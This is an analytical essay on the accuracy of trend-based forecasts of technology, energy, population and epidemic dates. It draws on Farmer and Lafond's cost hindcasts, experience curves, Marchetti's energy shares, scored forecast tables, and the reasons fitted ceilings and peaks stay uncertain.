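Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. This is probably because a shock to costs in one year tends to carry over into the next. When Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each year's shock carry over, the model matched the size of the errors over almost the whole range from one to twenty years. The overall distribution of errors also passed a statistical test.

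This evidence is good but weaker than it may sound, because Farmer and Lafond chose the figure of 63% to make the predicted errors match the observed ones. When they measured the carry-over in the individual cost series, the average was only about 25%, and the model failed the test with that value. They think a single value for all technologies is probably wrong. Still, adjusting one number gives little freedom to match thousands of forecasts over twenty horizons. They also found some evidence of bias at horizons beyond 11 years, with real progress slightly slower than forecast.

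The larger problem is the choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, sugar, and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14% a year over the period covered. They selected the technologies using each complete series, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Someone in 1970 who expected nuclear power to follow the usual downward curve would have made a large error that the hindcasts leave out. The results therefore apply to technologies that have kept improving, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones will. Expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were also too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

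### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond also made a real forecast, for the price of solar modules. With the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt and a drift of −0.10 a year, the central forecast for 2025 is

0.82 · e^(−0.10 × 12) = 0.82 × 0.301 = $0.25

in 2013 dollars. They had 33 yearly changes to work from, so the bracket in the error formula is 12 + 144/33 = 16.4. Related shocks raise it to 29.8. The square root of that is 5.5, and multiplying by K = 0.15 gives a standard deviation of 0.82 in the logarithm of the price. The 95% range for 2025 therefore runs from about $0.05 to $1.23, which is wide enough to include both a price collapse and a 50% increase.

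In 2025 Chinese manufacturers were exporting standard modules for roughly $0.10 a watt, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars. The central forecast for that year was more than three times the actual price. The forecast price doesn't fall to $0.07 until about 2037, so the modules reached that price some twelve years early. The actual price was still inside the 95% range, though near the bottom, with a forecast probability of about 7% for a price that low.

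The result depends on whose price one uses. American buyers, who pay more because of tariffs, paid about $0.28 a watt, or $0.20 in 2013 dollars. The forecast reaches that level in 2027, only two years late. Farmer and Lafond's data were average selling prices, which should lie between the American price and the Chinese export price. Chinese export prices in 2025 were also unusually low because factories were producing far more than they could sell, and many manufacturers were losing money.

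In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar power. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades and supplied 0.22% of the world's energy, while total energy use was growing by 2.6% a year. If both trends continued, solar would reach 20% of all energy after 13.7 years, in 2027. They presented this as a simple extrapolation, gave no error range, and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend.

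Solar output grew by about 28% a year from 2013 to 2024, when it supplied roughly 3% of the world's energy by the same measure. Farmer and Lafond's 2027 date will be wrong by several years at least, but the expert scenario they compared it with looks worse. That International Energy Agency scenario, which was meant to be favourable to renewables, had solar panels generating 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. They already generated about 7% in 2024, and will pass 16% around 2030 if recent growth continues.

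### Does production predict costs better than time?

Many engineers would argue that costs fall because companies learn from making things, not simply because years go by. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. In this relationship, called an experience curve or Wright's law, cost is proportional to Q^ω, where Q is the total number of units made so far and ω is a negative constant. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated ω at −0.38 for solar modules, which means that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by 23%.

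An experience curve doesn't give a date by itself. A forecaster also needs to know when cumulative production will double, and usually extrapolates that too. If production grows exponentially at a rate r, cost falls exponentially at a rate of ω × r, where ω is the exponent of the experience curve. The experience curve and Moore's law then agree. In the solar data, cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year and ω was 0.38. Their product is 0.121, the same as the rate at which prices fell.

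Lafond and his co-authors compared the experience curve (Wright's law) with the simple time trend on 51 technologies. The experience curve was only slightly more accurate, even though they gave it the advantage of the true future production figures. Cumulative production grows very smoothly even when yearly production jumps around, so it adds little information beyond the date. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had earlier tested six formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Wright's law was the most accurate, with the simple time trend close behind. Their forecast for solar electricity in 2020 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and new large solar plants averaged just under 6 cents that year.

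The world's installed solar capacity grew about twentyfold from 2013 to 2025, much less than the old exponential trend implied. With that growth, the experience curve gives a price of 0.82 × 20^(−0.38), or $0.26 a watt, almost the same as the time trend's $0.25. Knowing the true production would not have improved the forecast, because prices fell faster than either method predicted.

The choice matters more for policy. If production causes costs to fall, a government can make a technology reach a given price sooner by subsidizing demand, and a time trend can't represent that. Lafond and colleagues stress that the data don't settle the direction of causation, since lower prices also lead people to buy more. They also warn that their cost series come from published studies of experience curves, which probably favour technologies that follow one. *The structure of technological learning*, a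 2026 analysis of equipment for making hydrogen, finds that experience curves with the same learning rate give very different cost projections under different reasonable assumptions, such as whether manufacturers in one region learn from those in another.

### Trends against experts

Trend forecasts often miss, but planners need some forecast, and the usual alternative is to ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected experts' past cost forecasts and ran trend models, based on either time or production, using only the data available at various past dates. They then scored both against actual costs in 2019.

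In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs for five of the six. Meng and colleagues think this is because government policies and market forces were changing the whole energy sector at once. The six technologies therefore amount to fewer than six independent tests, and Meng and colleagues do not claim that models always beat experts. The comparison also goes back only ten years.

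Experts made the same kind of mistake in other energy forecasts. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks. The forecasts point to battery packs costing around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but packs reached that price in 2024, a date error of −26 years. A later survey, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, found that wind power costs also fell much faster than experts had predicted in 2015.

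Experts may be more useful when asked about a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much builders had to customize it for each site. They then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the ranges this method produced overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. The researchers ran this check after the outcomes were known, so it is a weaker test than a real forecast. Still, the method would give some warning about nuclear power stations, which are complex and, unlike solar panels, often differ from site to site.

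### Marchetti's dates for energy sources

In the 1970s the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti tried to predict when each source of energy would replace the one before it, using market shares rather than quantities. If f is a new source's share, he assumed that f/(1 − f), the ratio of its share to the combined share of all other sources, grows exponentially. The share itself then follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. On such a curve, a source that takes 50 years to go from 1% to 10% would take another 46 years to reach 50%.

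The shares of all energy sources have to add up to 100%, so Marchetti let the newer sources rise and the older ones decline along their own curves, and gave the remainder to the source in between. That source's share rises, peaks, and then declines. The method gives a date for every peak and every takeover.

The shares of wood, coal, oil and gas had followed the curves closely for about a century, through two world wars and a depression. Marchetti also reported that curves fitted to the years 1900 to 1920 accurately predicted the shares up to about 1970. He and his colleague Nebojsa Nakicenovic wrote that it was as though "the system had a schedule, a will, and a clock". If so, prices and policies would hardly matter, and forecasters could use the curves to predict the energy mix decades ahead. The curves implied that coal would become a minor fuel early in the twenty-first century, gas would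 supply more than half of the world's energy, and nuclear power would keep rising behind it.

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil later checked these forecasts and found that the shares had diverged from the curves soon after Marchetti published them. Coal supplied a little over a quarter of the world's commercial energy in the mid-1970s. Its share rose to about 30% around 2011 and was still above a quarter in 2024. Gas has reached only about a quarter. Nuclear power peaked at roughly 6% around 2000 and has since fallen to about 4%. The error in the predicted date of coal's fall to a marginal share can't be calculated yet, because that fall has not happened.

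Marchetti's method had passed a fifty-year hindcast, a longer test than most of Farmer and Lafond's, but it still failed almost immediately. One weakness is that he tested it on a single history whose outcome he already knew. Another is that market shares depend on every competing energy source, so a surprise in one changes the projected dates for all the others. Expensive oil after 1973 made coal attractive again, nuclear plants faced rising costs and public opposition, and China industrialized mainly on coal, roughly tripling its consumption between 2000 and 2013.

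## How often did the true date fall within the stated range?

Five of the 19 forecasts in the table below included a range for the date, and the true date fell within one of those ranges. That was Hubbert's range of 1965 to 1970 for the peak in US oil production, and it was correct only if the higher output since 2018 doesn't count.

The table covers well-known forecasts that were made from fitted curves and have a clear outcome. It leaves out future dates, such as 2048 for fisheries, and repeat forecasts of the same event by the same people. The last two rows have no date error because those events never happened.

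| Forecast | Made in | Kind of date | Forecast date | Stated range | Outcome | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 components on a chip | 1965 | threshold | 1974 | none | 1975 | +1 year |
| 134 million components on a chip | 1975 | threshold | about 1994 | none | 1995 | about +1 year |
| Dow Jones index at 40,000 | 2001 | threshold | 2020 | none | 2024 | +4 years |
| Desktop chips at 5.2 GHz | 2001 | threshold | 2005 | none | about 2020 | +15 years |
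| Solar modules at their actual 2025 price | 2015 | threshold | 2027 (US price) or 2037 (Chinese export price) | none | 2025 | −2 or −12 years |
| US oil output | 1956 | peak | 1965 | 1965–1970 | 1970, but higher since 2018 | +5 years, or at least +60 |
| US gas output | 1956 | peak | 1970 | none | 1973, but higher since 2011 | +3 years, or at least +55 |
| US AIDS cases | 1990 | peak | late 1988 | none | about 1993 | +4 or +5 years |
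| US Covid-19 deaths | 2020 | peak | mid-April 2020 | none | a week later, but higher in January 2021 | +1 week, or +9 months |
| Shanghai share prices | 2009 | peak | late July 2009 | 17–27 July | 4 August | about +2 weeks |
| S&P 500 share prices | 2002 | trough | early 2004 | none | October 2002 | about −1½ years |
| World oil output (Hubbert) | 1956 | peak | about 2000 | none | no peak by 2018 | at least +18 years |
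| World oil output (Deffeyes) | 2005 | peak | 2005 | none | no peak by 2018 | at least +13 years |
| World coal output | 2010 | peak | about 2011 | none | higher since | at least +10 years |
| Arctic nearly ice-free in summer (Maslowski) | 2012 | threshold | 2016 | 2013–2019 | not by 2026 | at least +10 years |
| Arctic nearly ice-free in summer (Wadhams) | 2012 | threshold | 2015–16 | 2015–2016 | not by 2026 | at least +10 years |
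| Coal a minor source of energy | 1970s | threshold | early 21st century | none | over a quarter of energy in 2024 | not yet measurable |
| US population levels off at 197 million | 1920 | ceiling | no year given | none | passed 197 million in the 1960s | never happened |
| World population reaches infinity | 1960 | infinity | 2026 | 2021–2032 | about 8.3 billion in 2026 | never happened |

Von Foerster's range has already failed, even though it runs to 2032, because population growth has been slowing for half a century. Only the Shanghai range came with a stated probability, 60%, so nobody can check the calibration of the other four. If all five had been independent 90% ranges, the chance that at most one would contain the true date would be about 1 in 2,000, compared with nearly 1 in 5 if they had been independent 50% ranges.

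Ranges for quantities contained the true value more often than ranges for dates. Three of the four did so: those for the 2025 price of solar modules, the 2020 cost of solar electricity, and Covid-19 deaths as forecast in March 2020. The range in the April forecast of deaths missed the actual figure. These ranges were wide, with the top at least four times the bottom in each, and about 25 times for solar modules.

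Five of the eight thresholds have been crossed, with errors from −12 to +15 years. The two most accurate forecasts were Moore's, for a quantity that a whole industry was trying to increase on schedule. Six of the nine turning points came within about five years of the forecast date, but four of those six forecasts looked ahead two years or less, and in three of the six cases output or deaths later rose above the first peak. Only one forecast was for a ceiling and only one was for a curve reaching infinity, which is too few to compare.

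The world oil rows count all oil, conventional and unconventional. *Comparison of global oil supply forecasts* (Bentley, Miller and colleagues, 2009) argues that most early models would have put the peak of conventional oil in 2005–2010 if they had allowed for the weaker demand after the price shocks of the 1970s. Even those corrected dates would be at least eight years too early for all oil.

### How the choice of cases affects the count

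Forecasts rarely become famous for being roughly right. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that believers in long-range forecasting list a few prescient forecasts, while sceptics list a few that failed badly. The table includes both kinds, such as Moore's law, which is famous for lasting so long, and the doomsday of 2026, which is famous for being absurd.

Selecting forecasts that made news probably raises the share of ranges that missed, because narrow ranges around dramatic events make news and are also the most likely to miss. The climate models' range of 2040 to 2100 for an ice-free Arctic attracted much less attention than Maslowski's forecast of 2016.

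Leaving out dates that are still ahead adds another bias. Suppose that in 2005 one forecaster had put the peak of world oil production in 2010 and another in 2050. Only the first forecast could be scored today. Dates that are too early therefore enter the table sooner than dates that are right or too late. This helps explain why, of the 17 events that have happened or still could, 15 came later than forecast or have not happened yet. Ranges probably contain the true date more often than one time in five, but we can't tell from these cases how much more often.

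### Larger samples of technology forecasts

A few researchers have scored hundreds of forecasts by a single rule. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested whether accuracy depended on any of nine attributes, such as forecasting method, type of technology and time horizon. Their sample contained 310 verifiable forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon before or after the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years and a thirty-year forecast by up to nine.

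Even with that allowance, most of the forecasts failed. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that Fye and colleagues found success rates of 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Only the forecasting method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, predicted the timing of events most accurately. Experts' forecasts had the largest share of events that happened at all.

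By the same rule, five of the 19 forecasts in the table (26%) succeed: both of Moore's, the Dow, and Hubbert's US oil and gas peaks. US oil is tested against Hubbert's own range, because Fye and colleagues used a forecast's stated range where it had one. The solar module forecast also succeeds if American prices count, which raises the share to 32%. The Covid-19 peak forecast misses by about a day. Both shares lie between the two rates that Fye and colleagues found. If a peak counts only when production never later exceeded it, the oil and gas forecasts fail and the share falls to between 16% and 21%. The famous cases are therefore not very different in accuracy from the larger sample, although most forecasts in that sample did not come from fitted curves.

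Muehlhauser, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 761 checkable forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and the first report of the UN's climate panel, and verified 435. The forecasts covered economics, population, energy and the environment as well as technology. Those based on trends were again more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate. Forecasts of more than 20 years scored no worse than ten-year forecasts, partly because the scoring rule allows larger errors for longer forecasts.

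Both studies found that events came early about as often as late, unlike the events in the table. But Mullins measures the date error from the year an event happened, which excludes events that have not happened, and these include some of the worst cases of forecasting too early a date.

Mullins also reports that every method beat an uninformed guess. Muehlhauser doesn't find the models of random guessing in either study convincing. It is hard to define a random forecast of, for example, fuel efficiency in 2000, and a forecaster can score well by choosing easy questions.

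Kott and Perconti found a much better record. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to rate them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Statements about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright (2002) had found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright credits the steady trends in cost and capability that forecasters could already see in 1967.

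The gap between 14% and 76% comes largely from the scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had a fully tested system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally by 2020, so a technology that arrived in 2001 counted as much as one that arrived in 2019. Their study shows that informed people could predict what would exist within 25 years, but gives little evidence that they could predict when it would arrive. Kott and Perconti also point out that the scoring doesn't penalize forecasters for technologies they failed to foresee.

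### Growth curves tested on later data

Nigel Meade cast doubt on long-term forecasts from growth curves in a review of market forecasting, *The use of growth curves in forecasting market development* (1984). He and Towhidul Islam later ran a large test, *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995). They used 25 series on the spread of telephones in 15 countries, fitted 17 kinds of curve to twenty years of each, and scored the forecasts on the next ten or eleven years. The simple logistic curve, a variant called the local logistic, and the Gompertz curve did significantly better than more elaborate formulas. (The Gompertz curve is also S-shaped, but it grows fastest at 37% of its ceiling instead of 50%, so it takes longer to level off.)

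Telephones were a favourable case because the number in a country levels off once people have about as many as they want. The test compared curves with one another, so it can help a forecaster choose an S-curve when there is good reason to expect a ceiling, but not determine whether there is one.

Choosing the right curve is harder when the data are less informative. In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), Meade and Islam listed 29 candidate curves and sorted them into three classes by when growth is fastest. Even when they tested their methods on artificial data, for which they knew the correct answer, the right class was easier to identify than the best curve, so they combined the forecasts from several curves. Peg Young had made a similar comparison of nine growth curves in 1993 and proposed using the characteristics of the data to choose a curve before fitting any.

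### Why ranges based on the fit are too narrow

Forecasters often calculate a range from the residuals, the gaps between the curve and the data used to fit it. Fitting makes these gaps as small as possible, so new data will usually lie further from the curve. Trying many formulas and keeping the one that fits best makes the gaps even smaller.

*Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) describes neural networks, which are very flexible formulas, fitted to airline data. Their errors were typically about twice as large on new data as on the data used to fit them. The more complicated networks forecast worse even though they fitted better. If errors follow the normal curve and double on new data, a "95%" range based on the fitting errors contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

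Outliers also make ranges too narrow, because normal-curve formulas treat very large errors as almost impossible. So does treating the estimated constants as exact, though Chatfield considers this a minor problem unless there are few data points. Model error is a larger problem, because residuals contain no information about a change that has not happened yet.

Chatfield cites a study by David Draper of ten economic models that used data up to 1980 to forecast the price of oil in 1990. The forecasts often differed greatly from one another, but none of the ten ranges contained the actual price. Draper estimated that a typical range, calculated as if its model were right, covered only about 20% of the total variance. The true spread was therefore more than twice as wide as the stated one, and a stated 95% range would contain the actual price about 62% of the time.

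In *Forecasting the U.S. Population with the Gompertz Growth Curve*, Pflaumer (2012) fitted five formulas to the US censuses from 1790 to 2010 and calculated 99% ranges from each. For 2050, the logistic curve gives 347 million to 423 million and the exponential curve gives 494 million to 638 million. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one must miss the true figure. The ranges did well over a shorter period. The 2020 census counted 331.4 million people, inside four of the five ranges and just 0.4 million below the exponential curve's range.

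The usual shortcuts for calculating a range don't work for growth curves, because the constants don't enter the formula in a simple way. Meade and Islam compared three other methods in *Prediction intervals for growth curve forecasts* (1995). One, bootstrapping, shuffles the residuals to create many artificial data sets and refits the curve to each. Chatfield reports that they found the resulting ranges "far too narrow". Bewley and Griffiths (2001) had more success with a Bayesian method, which starts with a spread of plausible constants and updates it with the data. For music CD sales in twelve countries, the width and lopsidedness of its ranges matched the outcomes better than those of standard methods.

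A simpler remedy is to calculate the range from past forecast errors instead of residuals. In 1971 W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman did this by hindcasting the number of business telephone lines, and Farmer and Lafond later did the same for many technologies at once. The resulting range reflects past breaks in the trend but not new kinds of break.

Chatfield warns that a realistic 95% range may be so wide that it is useful only for showing how uncertain the future is. The economist Clive Granger suggested stating 50% ranges instead, because they depend less on rare events and on the exact form of the model. Chatfield dislikes the idea because the true value should then fall outside the range half the time. For dates, one clear advantage of 50% ranges is that readers find out much sooner whether a forecaster's ranges are reliable.

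### What should a fitted date beat?

A ten-year error may be good or bad, depending on how well someone could have done without the curve. Muehlhauser found that past long-range forecasts seldom included this comparison. Evaluators can often add one afterwards.

The simplest forecast for comparison is no change, which assumes that a quantity stays at its latest value and so never crosses a new threshold. This is a poor forecast for computer chips, but it would have been more accurate than Maslowski's and Wadhams's forecasts for Arctic sea ice. The minimum extent of the ice in 2025 was practically the same as in 2010.

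A tougher comparison for a growing quantity is to assume **the same growth rate** will continue. Pflaumer tested this on the US population by fitting curves to the censuses up to 1890, then up to 1900 and so on, and using each fit to forecast every later census. He compared these forecasts with ones that continued the latest decade's growth rate. The table gives the typical error in the forecast growth rate, in percentage points a year. An error of 0.5 points makes a fifty-year forecast about 28% too high or 22% too low.

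| Years ahead | Logistic | Same growth rate | Gompertz | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 60 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The logistic curve was less accurate than constant growth, the simplest alternative, at every horizon up to sixty years, but the starting year mattered more than the horizon. The logistic curve was more accurate for forecasts starting in 1890, 1900 and 1910, and less accurate for all nine later starting years. Pearl and Reed's data ended in 1910, so they used the curve at the last starting year for which it was more accurate.

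Extrapolations that assume constant growth eventually fail too. In 1775 the Harvard professor Edward Wigglesworth noted that the population of the British colonies was doubling every 25 years. At that rate it would have reached 220 million in about 1936, roughly forty years before it actually did.

The parabola, which has no ceiling, was the most accurate at every horizon in the table. The physicist James Stevens fitted one to the censuses of 1790 to 1880, and his forecast for 2000 was only 2% too high. Pflaumer warns against generalizing from this, because nobody could have known in advance which formula would be most accurate. The figures for 100 years ahead also come from only three forecasts.

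In practice, the most important comparison is with expert judgement, but experts don't always beat simple rules. Pflaumer cites a study of the US Census Bureau's forecasts from 1947 to 1994, which used detailed assumptions about births, deaths and migration. The Bureau's typical error five years ahead was 0.30 percentage points a year, compared with 0.18 for constant growth. The Bureau did slightly better only at twenty years, with 0.43 compared with 0.46.

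Experts predicted that cheap batteries would arrive much later than they did, but most sea ice researchers were right to reject the extrapolated dates. Fye and colleagues' result suggests asking experts whether an event will happen and using a trend to estimate when.

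## Why does a close fit to the past not fix the date?

A curve can pass close to every data point and still leave the date very uncertain. Past data mostly determine how large a quantity is and how fast it is growing, which is nearly enough to date a threshold in the near future. Ceilings, peaks and critical times also depend on how the growth rate will change, and early data contain little information about that. The date is therefore uncertain even with the right formula, and with the wrong one it can be decades off despite an excellent fit.

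### How noise in the data becomes years

Suppose a quantity is at y₀ today and grows exponentially at a rate μ. It reaches a target Y after T years, when y₀ · e^(μT) = Y. Taking logarithms and dividing by μ gives

T = ln(Y/y₀) / μ

If a forecaster sets the target twice too high, the date comes out one doubling time too late, however good the fit.

The date also inherits the error in the forecast value. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk model, a forecast of the logarithm τ years ahead typically misses by K · √(τ + τ²/m), where K is the yearly noise and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The logarithm moves by μ a year, so dividing the miss by μ converts it into years:

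spread in T ≈ (K/μ) · √(τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years until the forecast date, and μ is taken as positive even when costs are falling. When the line slopes gently, a small vertical error produces a large error in the date.

The table applies this to five technologies from Farmer and Lafond's data. For each, the target is the price its trend reaches in ten years.

| Technology | Yearly fall, μ | Noise, K | Years of data | Typical error in the date |
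|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 38 | 1.7 years |
| Milk | 0.02 | 0.02 | 79 | 3.4 years |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 13 | 4.2 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 34 | 5.4 years |
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 40 | 14 years |

Shocks that carry over from one year to the next make these errors about a third larger, bringing them to 2.3 years for transistors and 19 years for aluminium. The figures for milk and aluminium are rough because Farmer and Lafond round μ to two decimals.

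The formula also becomes unreliable when it gives an error of 14 years on a date ten years away. Forty years of aluminium prices give a trend of 0.02 a year, plus or minus 0.013. The price would reach the target in 28 years at the slow end of that range and in six at the fast end. The range of possible dates therefore extends much further after the ten-year estimate than before it, and there is some chance that the price never reaches the target.

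Fast trends usually give tighter dates because noise grows more slowly than speed. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that the noise K is roughly 0.02 + 0.76μ, where μ is the trend's speed. The ratio of noise to speed is therefore about 1.8 for a trend of 2% a year, 1.0 for 10% and 0.8 for 50%. Extra speed helps slow trends a lot but makes little difference above about 10% a year. These are averages, and single technologies can stray far from them. In the table, milk prices give a tighter date than the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell about forty times as fast. A fast trend also reaches a given target sooner. A tenfold fall in price takes 4.6 years for transistors and 115 years for aluminium.

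This all assumes that μ stays the same. Farmer and Lafond found some support for that, since their forecasts improved when they used longer histories. If trends changed often, old data would have made the forecasts worse. But a fast trend reaches physical limits sooner, as clock speeds did. At the 26% a year that the chip industry projected, a quantity grows tenfold in ten years, but heat stopped the growth well before that. A range calculated from earlier clock speeds would have been only a few years wide, but the error was about 15 years.

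### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

With Q₀ in place of the constant b, the formula for a logistic curve becomes

Q(t) = Q₀ · e^(rt) / (1 + (Q₀/Q∞) · (e^(rt) − 1))

The numerator is plain exponential growth. The ceiling, Q∞, appears only in the denominator, which is very close to 1 as long as the quantity is a small fraction of the ceiling. During that time, Q(t) ≈ Q₀ · e^(rt), which does not depend on the ceiling.

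Suppose a quantity starts at 10 and grows at r = 0.1 towards a ceiling of 1,000. A second curve, with a ceiling of 10,000 and r = 0.0972, stays within 1.5% of it for the first twenty years. Few real data sets would be precise enough to distinguish the two. Yet yearly growth peaks in year 46 on the first curve and in year 71 on the second.

*Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) describes the same problem in models of epidemics, where some constants can remain much more uncertain than others even when the curve closely matches the case counts. If the forecaster knew that the curve was logistic, perfect data would solve the problem, because three exact values determine a logistic curve's three constants. But the curve may have another shape. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a quantity that grows exponentially until it reaches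 half its ceiling and only then slows down. Before that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even unlimited, perfect data can't distinguish them.

That example is artificial, but something similar can happen whenever the early cases differ from the later ones. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population with a small group and a large one. The groups' immunity levels and incubation periods differed between the two simulations. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged strongly. New products pose the same difficulty, because the first buyers are enthusiasts and their behaviour may be no help in predicting how many ordinary people will follow.

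Fitted S-curves are also biased towards low ceilings and early turning points. In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. The estimated turning point stayed close to the day of each forecast until the real one arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current value. Sandberg and colleagues cite a forecast from July 2020 that put the total number of Covid-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million, with a peak in late October. By September 2021 the total was at least ten times the forecast.

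The best-known estimate of how much of the curve a forecaster needs to see comes from Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker, who fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data with known ceilings. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.

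The rule is hard to use because a forecaster can't know that the data cover half of the curve without knowing the ceiling. Early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current value, so the data often seem to cover half of the curve when they cover much less. For example, when Pearl and Reed fitted a logistic curve to the US population, the last census count was 47% of their estimated ceiling, and the counts had errors far below 10%. A margin of 20% would have put the ceiling between 158 million and 237 million, but the population passed 237 million in the 1980s. Debecker and Modis's simulated data followed logistic curves, so their margin covers parameter error but not model error.

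Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, agrees that fitted curves flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows. He makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, which *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, also recommends. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error, which is a fair defence, but 18% is a large error for a number that changes by only a few people a year.

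Outside knowledge can reduce the bias. Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling from them, repeating this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. But individual estimates varied no less when they knew the growth rate, so a forecaster with only one set of data would still have a poor idea of the ceiling.

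### Turning points during an epidemic

An epidemic's peak is often only weeks away, so it should be easier to date than a distant ceiling, but slowing growth doesn't show that a peak is coming. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, tested this on the first wave of Covid-19 in Spain. In their model, people enter and leave confinement at rates estimated from the data, and a lockdown always slows the growth of infections at first. Infections then peak and fall if enough people stay confined, but otherwise exponential growth resumes at a lower rate, and the two paths look alike for a while.

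The model closely fitted Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. But its 95% range for the following weeks included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth, and it gave only a 26% chance of a peak under the existing measures. Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The peak doesn't prove the 26% estimate wrong, because the measures had changed.

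Even with better data, the forecasts would have remained uncertain. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free data from a simulated epidemic that confinement slowed but didn't stop. When they used only the growing phase, the possible paths still varied widely, and a few led to a peak. More days of data didn't always narrow the range. The end of the Spanish wave was no easier to date than its peak. Three weeks after the peak, the fitted dates for falling below 1,000 active cases still spanned about three months.

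Logistic curves hide this uncertainty because they all level off. As Castro and colleagues point out, such a curve can't represent an epidemic that slows down without stopping. Anyone who fits one assumes that a peak will come soon enough for the formula to hold, and the data affect only its date. IHME predicted the date of the first American peak well largely because it took the timing from Wuhan rather than estimating it from the early American data.

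### Why the date of infinity is so loose

For hyperbolic growth, the critical time T and the exponent k are hard to separate. The growth rate is k/(T − t), so a forecaster can double both k and the time remaining, T − t, without changing today's growth rate. Only past changes in the growth rate can separate them.

This lets us test the suggestion in *End of the world in 2026?* that a critical time of 2100, with k = 1.17, also fits the data behind von Foerster's 2026 date reasonably well. The table compares that pair of values with the original pair and with two others, chosen to give the original growth rate in 1958, the last year of data. All four curves pass through 3 billion people in 1960. The actual populations come from Johansen and Sornette.

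| Critical time | k | Growth rate in 1958 | Population in 1927, billions | Population in 1804, billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.87 | 0.99 | 1.4% | 2.02 | 0.91 |
| 2050 | 1.32 | 1.4% | 1.99 | 0.80 |
| 2100 | 1.17 | 0.8% | 2.34 | 1.25 |
| 2100 | 2.04 | 1.4% | 1.95 | 0.65 |
| Actual | | | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The suggested pair doesn't fit the past well. Its curve is 17% too high for 1927 and 25% too high for 1804, and its growth rate in 1958 is little more than half that of the original formula, which was itself too low for the years that followed. Such errors are easy to overlook on a graph that covers two thousand years. Raising k to 2.04 corrects the growth rate but makes the curve 35% too low for 1804.

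The date of 2050 is harder to reject. The curve that gives this date is almost exactly right for 1927 and 20% too low for 1804, when few countries had taken a census. So a forecaster in 1960 could have moved the date by 23 years, four times the published margin, by accepting a worse fit to the least reliable data.

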